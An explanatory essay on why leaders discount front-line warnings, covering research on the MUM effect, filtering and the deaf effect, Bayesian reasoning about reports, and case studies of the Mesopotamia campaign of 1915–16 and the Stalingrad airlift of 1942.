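# Why leaders discount warnings from the front line: cases from armies, spaceflight and AI companies

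## How a warning from below is made, passed on and judged

A ground-level warning is a report that a system or supply is failing, given by someone who uses, tests or runs it to someone with authority over it. The person giving it might be a submarine captain whose torpedoes do not explode, an engineer who has examined a rocket's seals, a soldier on a vehicle trial, or a tester who probes an AI model before its release. These people are front-line evaluators, who find out directly whether the system or supply works. Their superiors mostly learn this from reports, but usually know more about deadlines, budgets and the consequences of stopping.

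Armies, space agencies and AI companies (the firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) have all received warnings of this kind and carried on. The results were sometimes terrible, though in less famous cases nothing terrible happened. Researchers in several fields have studied parts of the problem. Social psychologists study how people deliver bad news, organisational researchers study what happens to messages as they move up a hierarchy, and information systems researchers study why managers keep paying for software projects that their own staff have reported as failing. Decision theory provides a standard for how much a warning should change a leader's mind.

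A warning can fail at three points. The person who sees the fault may keep quiet. Colleagues and managers may lose or soften the report as they pass it up, which is called filtering. Or someone with the power to act may receive and understand the report but carry on anyway, which is called the deaf effect. These failures look alike from outside because the programme continues in every case, but they need different remedies. Making leaders more open-minded helps only if reports reach them, and a hotline won't help when a leader has already read the report and decided to carry on.

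### Keeping quiet

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described a general reluctance to pass on bad news and named it the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Fear of blame is the obvious explanation, so they wanted to know whether people would still hold back when they had nothing to fear. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* lists the influences they set out to exclude: how the recipient had treated the messenger before, any working relationship between the two, any connection between the messenger and the news, and obvious rewards or punishments for delivering it.

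Participants in the experiment had good or bad news for a man called Glen, and they were more willing to pass it on when they expected it to please him. Vaswani (2014), in a short blog summary of the study, adds that all but one delivered the message once Glen prompted them. If that is right, very few had decided to hide the news and most were waiting to be asked.

Later experiments have reproduced the effect without settling its cause. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) describes an experiment with 165 pairs of women, in which one woman gave good or bad news to a close friend or a stranger while the experimenters timed her response. The women were reluctant to give bad news to friends and strangers alike, and the results best fitted self-presentation, meaning that they were protecting how they came across. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* supports a different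 explanation. In that experiment, 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good, whatever the channel, and the pattern looked more like a private fear of upsetting the recipient.

This disagreement has some bearing on how much anonymous reporting helps. An employee who worries about her own image may well speak up if the report carries no name, but anonymity is less useful to one who just doesn't want to upset a colleague who has spent four years on the project.

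*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried news that was good or bad for the addressee, and important or trivial. Strangers who found the cards sent on more of the good news than the bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. These strangers had no career at stake and would never meet the addressee, so fear of reprisal cannot fully explain why people withhold bad news. Some employees would probably still withhold it in a workplace that abolished reprisals.

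None of these messengers worked for the recipient, however. Rosen and Tesser deliberately removed rank, blame and punishment, all of which exist in a workplace. There, the person who receives the warning may have chosen the system, set the reporter's pay, or decide that the reporter is at fault. People would probably be more reluctant under those conditions, but the experiments can't show how much more. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) came closer to working life in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, a study of reluctance to report bad news about software projects. They treated reporting inside and outside the organisation as separate choices, and varied how much harm the project's failure would do. Management researchers use the term organisational silence when a whole workforce habitually keeps quiet.

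### Between the bottom and the top

Once sent, a report usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can stop the work. Much of what they do to it is useful. *Organizational Information Systems* distinguishes four things that happen to a message along the way. Routing sends it only to the units that need it. Summarising shortens it while keeping its meaning. Delay depends on the priority it is given, and often makes the organisation more effective. Modification changes its meaning, either through misunderstanding or because someone has a motive to change it. The first three are unavoidable because no chief executive could read every fault report, but a leader who receives only a summary will find it hard to tell whether its meaning has been changed.

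O'Reilly's *Barriers to Effective Communication*, a textbook chapter, uses "filtering" only for deliberate manipulation, such as a manager telling the boss what the boss wants to hear. It adds that each extra level of hierarchy creates another opportunity for filtering, and that some filtering will occur wherever people differ in status. *Straight Talk*, on bad news and electronic communication, starts from the premise that people often delay bad news or make it sound better than it is.

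Filtering in the wider sense, meaning any loss or softening of a warning between layers, doesn't require such a motive. In an invented case, a trials crew writes that the brakes failed in six stops out of thirty. Their supervisor, who has to condense the reports of five crews, writes that one crew has had intermittent braking problems. The programme manager puts braking on a list of eleven issues under investigation. The head of department reads that trials are continuing and that the team is working through some technical issues. Nobody has lied, but the head of department can't tell from this report that the brakes failed in one stop out of five.

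Small losses at each layer of management add up quickly. Suppose four layers stand between the crew and the decision-maker, and each passes a warning on with probability 0.8. If the layers act independently, the warning reaches the decision-maker with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Most warnings are lost, even though every manager passes on four in five of those they receive and could fairly claim to be conscientious.

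A second route helps. If another chain of four layers carries the same warning independently, both chains must fail for it to be lost. Each fails with probability 0.59, so the warning gets through with probability 1 − (0.59 × 0.59), which is 0.65. Other arrangements give other results:

| Arrangement (each layer passes the warning on with probability 0.8) | Chance that it arrives |
| --- | --- |
| One route, four layers | 0.41 |
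| Two routes of four layers that share the top two layers | 0.56 |
| Two routes of four layers that share only the top layer | 0.61 |
| One route, two layers | 0.64 |
| Two independent routes of four layers | 0.65 |
| One route of four layers, plus an independent route with a single layer | 0.88 |

The 0.8 is made up, so the rows are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Cutting the chain from four layers to two helps about as much as adding a second chain. A short route past the managers helps far more than either. This is the arithmetical case for a protected channel, a route that avoids the reporter's own managers and shields the reporter from reprisal.

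The weak assumption here is that managers judge warnings independently. If the managers on both routes know that the chief is sick of hearing about brakes, they will tend to drop the same warnings, and the second route will add much less than 0.24. Within a single route, shared judgement lets more warnings through. If all four managers would pass on the same four warnings out of five, then four out of five would reach the top. The calculation therefore gives a rough estimate for an organisation where each layer applies its own test, and a poor one where everybody already knows which subjects are welcome.

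The reporter can make the same calculation. Someone who thinks a warning has a 41% chance of reaching the leader, and that the leader would act on half of those that arrive, expects to change something about one time in five, but is certain to have an awkward conversation with the supervisor. When supervisors filter out warnings and leaders ignore them, people lower down stay silent even if they are neither timid nor indifferent.

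### How far a warning should move a leader

Most systems have no serious fault, and users report faults in sound equipment too, so a leader who stopped work at every report would stop far too often. How much a leader should believe a single report depends on how likely the fault seemed beforehand and how much more often people make such a report when the fault is real than when it is not.

Suppose that 5% of systems of some type have a serious design fault, and that a report of malfunction is four times as likely if this one has the fault as if it does not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply in the form of odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Each independent report multiplies the first number by four:

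- after one report the odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%;
- after two they are 16 to 19, or 46%;
- after three they are 64 to 19, or 77%.

So a leader who hears one report and still thinks the system is probably sound is reasoning correctly, and will be right about five times in six. By the third report, that opinion is hard to defend. Accounts of famous disasters tend to hide that discounting a single warning can be reasonable, because a warning that came to nothing seldom leads to an inquiry.

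A leader who attributes every report to user error assumes, in terms of the formula, that crews would report malfunctions just as often whether or not the design was at fault. The multiplier is then one instead of four, and the estimate stays at 5% after three reports or thirty. User error may be the right explanation of any particular report, but explaining every report this way is dangerous because no amount of testimony from users could then count against the design. Only a different sort of evidence, such as a test that doesn't involve the users, can change this leader's estimate.

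These two leaders have plenty of room for honest disagreement. Someone who thinks a report is only twice as likely when the fault is real than when it is not will reach 30% after three reports, where the first leader reached 77%. The reports may also not be independent. If three crews all heard the same story in the same canteen, their reports count for something closer to one than to three, so a leader can fairly ask how each crew came to know.

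Silence is also evidence, but weaker evidence than it seems to leaders. Suppose a crew always reports a real fault, reports one a quarter of the time when there is none, and sends its reports through the four layers described above. A leader who hears nothing should then lower the estimated probability of a fault only from 5% to about 3.3%. Hearing nothing would rule out a fault if every report were sure to arrive, so leaders who take a quiet week as reassurance are assuming that reports reach them.

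A leader who believes a warning still has to decide whether to stop the work. Let *p* be the probability of failure if the work goes on, *L* the loss from a failure, and *C* the loss from stopping. Going on causes an average loss of *p* × *L*, while stopping causes a certain loss of *C*. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*.

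Assume for simplicity that the system will fail if and only if it is faulty. If stopping would cost £1 million and failure £10 million, the threshold is 10%. One report, which raises the probability of a fault to 17%, is enough to justify stopping, even though the leader still believes, correctly, that the system is probably fine. If failure would cost only £2 million, the threshold is 50%, and two reports, which raise the probability to 46%, are not quite enough. If failure would cost £100 million, the threshold is 1%, and the leader should not have started without a check, since the probability was already 5% before anyone complained.

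A leader can therefore be right to disbelieve a warning and still be wrong to proceed. Engineers and managers often confuse these two judgments when they argue, with one side insisting that the fault is real and the other that nobody has shown it. The rule also shows the problem with asking those who want to stop to prove that the system will fail, as managers asked engineers to do before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. That demand sets the threshold for stopping close to 100%, which makes sense only if stopping would do about as much harm as the disaster.

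The rule is crude because it assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss, and in war a halt may itself cause deaths. Leaders can seldom estimate *p* or *L* well, but they often have a third option, which is to pause briefly and test. If a trial costs £50,000 and would reliably reveal the fault, it is worth running even when the fault is very unlikely. Ordering an investigation is usually a better response to a first report than believing or dismissing it.

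### Hearing the warning and carrying on

The experiments suggest that most people, leaders or not, discount too much by that standard. They also give some idea of what makes it worse.

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term "deaf effect" in 2001, in a study of auditors who had reported major problems in software projects and found that nobody acted. According to Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, they described several such cases but did not propose reasons for them. Cuellar looked for reasons in a role-play with 105 undergraduates. Each student played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it back for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the reporter was and whether reporting such problems was part of the reporter's job. Both factors, along with the students'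 own sense of the risk, affected whether they saw the report as relevant. Students who saw it as relevant were more willing to change course.

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, had already found the same pattern in an experiment where the reporter was an auditor. The reporter's credibility affected how relevant the warning seemed, which in turn affected the decision. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, also found that people ignore a reporter who lacks credibility or the official role. Men were more likely than women to ignore the warning because they saw less risk and were more willing to take it. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, adds that people are also more likely to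 ignore warnings when they have an illusion of control or feel that their surroundings are highly political. These four works come from one overlapping group of researchers and rely heavily on laboratory role-play, so they should not count as four independent confirmations.

It was sensible for the students to consider a reporter's credibility. A credible reporter's reports coincide with real faults more often, which is what the multiplier in Bayes' rule measures. It is harder to justify considering the reporter's official role. Reporting on a project is an auditor's job, not a gunner's, but the gunner saw the shell fail to explode. An organisation that listens mainly to people with the right job title will tend to discount its front-line evaluators, however good their evidence.

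Research on advice gives firmer numbers. In the standard experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the participant moves toward the other person's. Someone who guesses that a jar holds $40 in coins, learns that an adviser said $60, and settles on $45 has moved $5 across a $20 gap, a weight of 0.25. When both people are equally good at estimating, the best policy is generally to average the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5.

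*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. The apparent quality of the advice was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave it. Age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference. Because neutral advisers got only slightly more weight than bad ones, a warning from someone the leader has never met may get little more weight than one from someone who seems unreliable.

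In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) concluded from four studies that power makes people more confident and that this confidence leads them to discount advice. In the largest experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. They all then saw an adviser's answers, which were correct to the nearest dollar. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, against 0.26 in the control group and 0.28 in the low-power group. The high-power group was also more confident in its first guesses (4.32 on a seven-point scale, against 3.96 and 3.90), though those guesses were no more accurate.

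In a further experiment, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities after receiving real advice of mixed quality. High-power students gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and low-power students gave it 0.25. The high-power students' average error was $10,015, against $8,748 for the low-power students. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086), so the evidence that power makes people less accurate is weak. The low-power students also gave the advice too little weight, as their average error would have fallen to $8,250 if they had always averaged their estimates with their adviser's.

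The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to enter business school, asked them how much power they had at work, and had their co-workers rate how far they took others' views into account. The plain correlation between the two was −0.09, which is not statistically significant. It became significant, at −0.12, only after the researchers adjusted for sex, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader. See and colleagues call the survey results strong support for their hypotheses, which seems to overstate them. The survey also found a much larger correlation, 0.57, between taking advice and being seen as a good leader.

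Writing for a few minutes about a remembered success is also very different from commanding an army or running a company, and psychologists have argued about how reliably such exercises work. Bailey and colleagues did not examine power, so their much larger pool of data is not evidence for or against the effect. Taken at face value, the results show that power lowers the weight of advice by 0.06 to 0.09. That adds up over many decisions, but it is smaller than the gap between the weight ordinary participants give advice and the weight that would serve them best, so most of the discounting in these experiments would happen whether or not the person had power.

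Leaders may also discount warnings because they are committed to a course they chose. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw described escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course when they are personally responsible for choosing it. ("Escalation" here does not mean passing a warning up to someone who can stop the activity.) The experimental evidence for the idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. Writers on failed projects and lost wars invoke it almost automatically because it fits many disasters so well.

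Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to reproduce Staw's result with 365 participants and found no sign of escalation. Their participants put more money into the projects that looked more promising. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists that attempt as a failure and another, from 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans before collecting data, reports partial support for Staw. These results suggest that personal responsibility sometimes makes people persist, but a claim that it did so in a particular case needs evidence from that case.

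*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments on the tendency to persist because of what one has already spent. Surveys show this tendency clearly, but earlier studies of actual behaviour were few and inconsistent. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran experiments with innovation managers and found that clinging to a failing project and dropping a promising one too early had different effects on how the managers treated the next project. A leader who carries on against advice may be remembering an occasion when the advice was wrong.

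The stopping rule suggests that a leader can have a reason to persist without making any error of judgement. Take the case where stopping costs the organisation £1 million and failure costs £10 million, so that it should stop when the probability of failure reaches 10%. Suppose the leader chose the system, and admitting the mistake would hurt the leader as much as losing another £4 million. Stopping then costs the leader the equivalent of £5 million, and the threshold rises to 50%. Two independent reports that put the probability of failure at 46% will not persuade this leader to stop, though the leader may have understood both and calculated correctly. If the leader would also be blamed for a failure, and the blame would hurt as much as losing £4 million, the threshold falls to 36%. It falls much less if the failure is likely to happen after the leader has moved to another post.

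## Mesopotamia, 1915–16: officers threatened for reporting shortages

In November 1914 the Government of India landed an army at the head of the Persian Gulf, in what is now southern Iraq, to fight the Ottoman Empire and protect British oil installations. The expedition, called Force D, took Basra within weeks and spent 1915 advancing up the Tigris towards Baghdad. In late November it fought the Ottoman army at Ctesiphon, lost about a third of its fighting strength, and fell back to Kut, some 100 miles south-east of Baghdad. The Ottomans besieged it there, and it surrendered in April 1916 after every attempt to relieve it had failed.

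General Sir John Nixon commanded the force from April 1915 to January 1916. He answered to General Sir Beauchamp Duff, the Commander-in-Chief in India, who worked from Simla and Delhi. Duff answered to the Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, who answered to Austen Chamberlain, the Secretary of State for India in London. The Mesopotamia Commission's *Report of the Commission Appointed by Act of Parliament* (1917) reproduces many of the letters and telegrams they exchanged, so readers can follow the warnings almost day by day.

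### An advance without boats

Mesopotamia had hardly any roads, and the rivers flooded the plain for part of the year, so most of the army's food, ammunition and reinforcements had to go by water. Ocean-going ships could get as far as Qurna. The Tigris above Qurna was narrow, winding and shallow, and a steamer that needed more than about three and a half feet of water might run aground in the low season.

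Commander Hamilton of the Royal Indian Marine, the Indian government's shipping service, had surveyed the river before the war. On 23 November 1914 he advised the general staff to ask at once for 12 river steamers, because new ones would take a year to build. The staff did not think the matter urgent. In January Nixon's predecessor, General Barrett, asked for seven, which India bought and delivered by May. Jagdish (2023) writes in *The Medical Services in the Mesopotamian Campaign from 1914 to 1915* that Barrett also telegraphed exact specifications for suitable vessels and got no response. That would fit Nixon's complaint in May that the new steamers sat too deep in the water for the upper river.

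The Mesopotamia Commission compared the load that the available boats could carry up from Basra with the load the force needed:

| Date | Tons a day available | Tons a day needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1915 | 150 | 208 |
| April 1916 | 250 to 300 | 598 |
| August 1916 | 450 | 650 |

Capacity had also been about 150 tons a day in May, August and October 1915, and in each of those months Nixon's superiors authorised a further advance. The army therefore travelled 243 miles by river from Qurna to Kut, and then set out for Baghdad, with no more carrying capacity than it had at the start.

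In July 1915 Nixon's chief of staff, General Kemball, wrote in a memorandum that the force had enough troops for two operations at once but too few steamers to move them. Without more boats, he warned, it was running "grave risks of a breakdown at possibly a serious moment". Nixon sent the memorandum to India with a request for 17 specially built vessels and 43 barges. London received the request by telegraph on 4 August and ordered the vessels in November. The first tug arrived the following April.

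The memorandum got lost, though no one tried to hide it. It reached London attached to a list of boats, so the military branch of the India Office treated it as an equipment order and passed it to the stores branch. The War Office received a copy, but with no letter pointing out what it said. Chamberlain did not see it, and the Cabinet approved the advance on Baghdad without knowing about the shortage. The Mesopotamia Commission thought the warning might well have stopped the advance if it had reached Chamberlain and the Cabinet. Meanwhile, the general staff in India wrote that the expedition had plenty of river craft and used this as an argument for going to Baghdad.

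Nixon had also undercut his own warning. He asked for boats that he knew would take many months to arrive, then recommended advancing without them. In late October one of his officers estimated that the reinforcements Nixon expected would need another 12 steamers and 24 barges, but Nixon apparently did not pass this estimate on to India or London. Anyone in Simla who compared his requests with his plans could reasonably have concluded that he would manage.

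### Major Carter and the *Medjidieh*

The medical services were short of almost everything. India had doubled the force to two divisions in early 1915 but sent no extra hospitals, and each division had 12 sections of field ambulance (mobile medical units) instead of 20. Wounded men travelled to the river in mule carts without springs, then downriver on steamers that had just carried up animals or stores. Surgeon-General Hathaway, the force's chief medical officer, asked for a hospital steamer in August 1915 but let the matter drop when he was refused.

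His predecessor, Colonel Hehir, had coped with similar shortages by borrowing staff and having ordinary boats cleaned for each batch of patients. Casualties were few, and this worked. The Mesopotamia Commission praised his energy but concluded that his success had blinded him to the danger, so he never pressed India for equipment that the force was bound to need later. His skill at improvising also made it harder for his superiors to see that anything was wrong.

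More than 3,500 men were wounded at Ctesiphon, but the medical authorities had reportedly been given enough boats for only 500. Major R. Markham Carter of the Indian Medical Service was waiting at Basra with the hospital ship *Varela* when the steamer *Medjidieh* arrived on the evening of 6 December. She and her barges carried more than 600 sick and wounded. Many had been aboard for 13 days, and 28 had died on the way. Carter later told the commissioners that what he had taken from a distance for ropes hanging from the ship was dried excrement. Men with dysentery and open wounds lay crowded on deck, some with splints made from whisky boxes. The commissioners accepted his account but noted that conditions were probably better on two boats that had been prepared in advance.

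Two days before the *Medjidieh* arrived, Chamberlain had telegraphed for news of the wounded. He received his answer the day after. These are the main statements that officials made about the evacuation over the rest of the month:

| Date in December 1915 | From and to | What it said about the wounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7th | Nixon's headquarters to Chamberlain | "General condition of wounded very satisfactory"; the medical arrangements "worked splendidly" |
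| 14th | Carter to the Director of Medical Services in India | Men with severe fractures had lain for 13 days on bare decks, soaked in their own discharges |
| 15th | Surgeon-General MacNeece, the Director, to the Chief of the General Staff in India | "The whole business is bad" |
| 18th | Hathaway to MacNeece | A detailed account of the evacuation that mentioned no unusual suffering |
| 25th | Nixon to India | The evacuation was "extraordinarily well carried out" |
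| 30th | Duff to Hardinge | Official reports "indicate nothing wrong except the shortage of river transport" |

Hathaway admitted he had helped write the telegram of 7 December. He had worked hard to get the wounded onto the boats and had come down the river with them, so he must have known their condition. He and Nixon said they had meant no deception. They were relieved to have brought the men away from a pursuing enemy, and Hathaway said he had wanted to pay tribute to the people who had done it. Relief might explain the telegram of the 7th, but it doesn't explain the reports of the 18th and 25th well, because by then both men could have questioned the doctors and the patients.

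Carter said that he had insisted on seeing Nixon in person so that the general would know how the wounded had arrived. Hathaway wrote to MacNeece that Nixon had ordered him and General Cowper, the force's Deputy Adjutant and Quartermaster-General, to deal with Carter for his "objectionable remarks". Cowper told the Mesopotamia Commission that he had threatened Carter, as "a meddlesome interfering faddist", with arrest and the loss of his hospital ship.

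Carter's ship ran between Basra and Bombay, so he could bypass the headquarters that had threatened him, and he posted his report from Bombay on the 14th. He worded it carefully, praising the medical staff on the boats, blaming the lack of hospital steamers, and saying that he was writing to protect his colleagues from outside criticism. MacNeece boarded the *Varela* at Bombay the same day and saw the patients, so his letter of the 15th was a second eyewitness account.

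Colonel Hehir, who was still with the army, had no such route. When Hathaway took over, Hehir had offered him advice at the request of the medical director in India. Hathaway resented it so much that Hehir stopped raising even the matters that his duty required him to raise.

### General Cowper's turn

As quartermaster, Cowper was responsible for moving men and supplies up the river to relieve Kut. When one relief attack took place on 21 January 1916, 10,000 infantry were in the country but could not reach the front in time for lack of boats. On 8 March, about 12,000 could not. Cowper telegraphed to India that the relief would fail without more river transport. Duff replied that more was coming, but called Cowper's demands for shipping "querulous" and "petulant" and warned that if he received any more of them, he would remove Cowper at once and refuse him further employment. Newspapers reprinted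 the warning the following year.

Duff objected to how Cowper had made the request, though he had not ignored it, and the threat could only discourage the next one. Cowper was right about the boats. The Mesopotamia Commission found that their shortage was the chief cause of the failure to relieve Kut. It also found that no vessel requested after January 1916 could have arrived in time to help, so a politer answer would not have saved the garrison. The requests that mattered were those made in 1914 and 1915.

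The India Office in London was just as hard to persuade, though it didn't threaten anyone. Steamers on the upper Tigris travelled with a barge lashed to each side and got round the tight bends by bumping off the banks. Force D had asked for barges with pointed bows because that shape had worked there for years, but the India Office ordered square ones. In March 1916 Nixon's successor, General Lake, protested that they would fail. Officials answered that their own design was in many respects superior to anything on the river, and directed that another 25 have the same bows. The army tried 42 square-ended barges on the Tigris and condemned them all.

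### Why the reports stopped

The Mesopotamia Commission gave most weight to economy in explaining why officers kept quiet, though it admitted that it had no proof. Years of saving money had taught officers in India not to make expensive requests. Reporting a defect usually meant asking for money and often invited blame, so an officer had two reasons to say nothing. Fear of blame seems the more convincing motive in December 1915, when Hathaway was describing the results of his own arrangements.

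The hope of taking Baghdad also made shortages look less important. Barrett and then Nixon had asked for a railway from Basra to Nasiriyah. India's finance minister disliked the cost but would have referred the matter to London if Duff had certified the line as a military necessity. Duff decided that capturing Baghdad would largely remove the need for it. The government rejected the railway in November 1915, citing expense. The War Office later built it, and the lines in Mesopotamia took eight or nine months to complete, less time than many of the boats took.

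Control of the campaign was also divided. London decided its aims and India ran it, and each wanted the other to pay for it and find the troops. In October 1915 Duff's headquarters concealed from London that it had two infantry brigades, three cavalry regiments and three batteries to spare. His military secretary explained in a letter that London would send nothing if India showed "the least sign of willingness" to provide troops itself. Something similar happened with doctors. In August 1915 Chamberlain asked whether the force needed medical staff or supplies, and Hardinge, on the army's advice, replied that his government had arranged for doctors and medicines. A fortnight later Hathaway reported that he was 17 medical officers short. The head of the army's medical services in London testified that he could have met any request at any time.

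Duff understood part of the problem. On 30 December he wrote to Hardinge that "officers will not mention such matters either to me or my Staff", because they feared seeming to blame the people they served under. This is the MUM effect in a setting where rank and career concerns also discouraged officers from speaking up. But Duff also told the commissioners that he paid strong attention only to complaints that carried a name, and that looking into anonymous ones was "simply a waste of time". By his own account, then, most honest complaints would reach him anonymously, and he would therefore ignore them.

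### How the facts came out

Chamberlain's best information came from outside the chain of command. Members of Parliament passed on anxious enquiries, and somebody sent him a letter in which an officer called his public assurances "eyewash". He wrote to Hardinge repeatedly in the autumn of 1915, and on 3 December begged him "not to be content with easy assurances". Hardinge pressed Duff, who sent MacNeece to Mesopotamia in January with vague instructions to confer about medical needs. MacNeece went no further than Basra. Hathaway apparently told him nothing about the hospital camp at Sheikh Saad, where about a thousand men then lay on filthy ground with hardly anyone to treat them.

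The fighting that month caused a breakdown even worse than the one after Ctesiphon, and the rumours grew. Duff told Lake that he feared "a serious scandal", and in March he appointed Sir William Vincent and General Bingley to investigate. Their instructions at first excluded Ctesiphon, so they had to ask permission to investigate it. In June 1916 they reported to the Indian government, which did not publish their findings. Parliament then set up its own commission, which questioned more than 100 witnesses. *Mesopotamia Blunders*, a newspaper account cabled from London on 27 June 1917, announced the publication of the commission's report.

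By March 1916 the wounded were being treated better. The army had no more river transport in proportion to its needs than before, but it had more medical staff and better organisation. The Mesopotamia Commission reasonably took this as evidence that much of the earlier suffering had not been due to a lack of boats. It also found no sign of concealment after Nixon and Hathaway left. The decisive changes were therefore the departure of the people who had been writing the reports, the arrival of more staff and, later in 1916, the transfer of the campaign to the War Office, which had more money and eventually sent or ordered more than 700 river craft.

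### Blame and defence

The commissioners held India's government mainly responsible for the lack of boats and blamed Nixon for recommending advances without them. They found Hathaway unfit for high administrative office, commended Carter, and criticised Hardinge for not using his authority more forcefully. They censured Duff more severely, for failing to supervise the medical services and for refusing to believe rumours that were true.

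Nixon argued that the authorities in India should have found out what his force needed, instead of leaving him to press for every boat. Duff said that London had kept extending the campaign at short notice, that he had met the demands that reached him, and that every campaign produced complaints, many of them frivolous. The Mesopotamia Commission answered that Duff had known since December 1914 that the army might go to Baghdad, and had himself supported each advance beyond Qurna. It also said that the rumours might have justified an enquiry even if they were too weak to justify action.

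Blaming Duff because the rumours turned out to be true relies partly on hindsight, since he had to judge them before he knew whether they were. But he also failed his own test. At a conference Duff attended on 23 December, MacNeece, a named officer and Duff's own medical director, described the suffering after Ctesiphon. A week later Duff wrote his reassuring letter to Hardinge.

The commissioners found no urgent need for the advances of 1915, which went ahead with too few boats when waiting would have done little harm. They excused the generals who attacked in early 1916 with the same shortage, because those generals believed that the garrison at Kut was about to starve.

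The Attorney General, Sir Frederick Smith, complained in the House of Commons that the report was a "cemetery of reputations", but according to Jagdish he did not dare to dispute its findings. Jagdish's work on the diaries of medical units and their commanders broadly supports the Commission, including its criticism of secretive senior officers, but he puts more weight on older weaknesses. In 1912 the head of the Indian Medical Service had warned that the army had too few medical officers to mobilise even on a small scale, and nobody acted. Jagdish summarises the historian Mark Harrison as blaming government meanness, strategic overreach and operational misjudgement. On either view the commanders of 1915 inherited much of the shortage, so the Commission was somewhat hard on individuals, but the commanders were responsible for the telegram of 7 December.

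Chamberlain resigned, which Orient XXI attributes to the severity of the report. The Commission had called his letters admirable. The only fault it found in his handling of the wounded was that he kept writing private letters to Hardinge when he could have sent a formal despatch, which the army in India could not have ignored.

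## Stalingrad, 1942–43: an airlift ordered against the advice of its commanders

On 19 November 1942 Soviet armies attacked the Romanian troops guarding the flanks of the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, an industrial city on the Volga. By 23 November they had surrounded about 250,000 men. Adolf Hitler ordered the trapped army to stay where it was and the Luftwaffe, the German air force, to supply it until a relief force could break through. The Luftwaffe delivered well under half the minimum the army needed, the relief force got no closer than 35 miles, and the last German troops surrendered on 2 February 1943. The Soviets took about 108,000 prisoners, of whom about 6,000 came home.

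Senior officers in the Mesopotamia case could claim that nobody had told them, but the commanders who had to carry out the Stalingrad airlift told almost everyone except Hitler, within hours of hearing about it, that it could not work. Hayward (1997), in *Stalingrad. An Examination of Hitler's Decision to Airlift*, reconstructed what they said and when, largely from their diaries. Some of the best-known scenes come from memoirs and post-war interviews, and by then most of the people involved had reason to blame somebody else.

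### Four days in November

Hitler was at his house in the Bavarian Alps when the attack began. On 20 November he sent for General Hans Jeschonnek, the Luftwaffe's chief of staff, because Hermann Göring, its commander-in-chief, was busy with a conference on oil. Hitler told him that the Soviets would soon cut off Sixth Army and that Field Marshal Erich von Manstein would lead a force to relieve it. Jeschonnek said that the Luftwaffe could supply the army in the meantime if it used bombers as well as transport aircraft and had adequate airfields at both ends. He pointed out that it had kept 100,000 encircled men alive at Demyansk the winter before.

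Jeschonnek had made no calculations and had not asked the commanders at the front. He also thought the question was about a short emergency. HistoryNet describes his assurance as confirming a decision Hitler had already made, and Hayward agrees that it suited what Hitler already wanted.

On the 21st Hitler ordered General Friedrich Paulus, the commander of Sixth Army, to stand firm and told him that orders about an airlift would follow. General Martin Fiebig, whose air corps covered Stalingrad, telephoned Paulus's chief of staff, Schmidt, to ask how the army expected to get its supplies. Schmidt said they would have to come by air. Fiebig replied that supplying a whole army by air was impossible, and he called again at seven the next morning to repeat the warning. He wrote his report of these calls on 26 January 1943, when the airlift had failed and he had a strong reason to show that he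 had objected. But the diary of his superior, General Wolfram von Richthofen, supports his account.

Richthofen, who commanded the air fleet responsible for all of southern Russia, wrote on the 21st that he was making every effort to convince Sixth Army that he didn't have the aircraft to supply it. He spent the evening on the telephone to Göring, Jeschonnek, General Kurt Zeitzler, who was the army's chief of staff, and General von Weichs, who commanded Paulus's army group. He told them all that Sixth Army should break out at once. He also tried to call Hitler, who liked and admired him, but nobody would put him through.

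Weichs came to agree with Richthofen. On the 22nd or 23rd he warned the High Command that even in good weather the available aircraft could carry only a tenth of what Sixth Army needed each day. On the 22nd General Wolfgang Pickert, the senior Luftwaffe officer in the pocket, gave Paulus and Schmidt the same advice in person. By Pickert's account, the only one that survives, Schmidt replied that the airlift simply had to be done and that the men could eat the army's horses.

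Göring reached Hitler's house the same day. Hitler asked whether he still supported the airlift, and Göring said it could be done. Göring later told a friend that Hitler had warned him the army was lost if the Luftwaffe failed, and that he therefore had to agree or take the blame.

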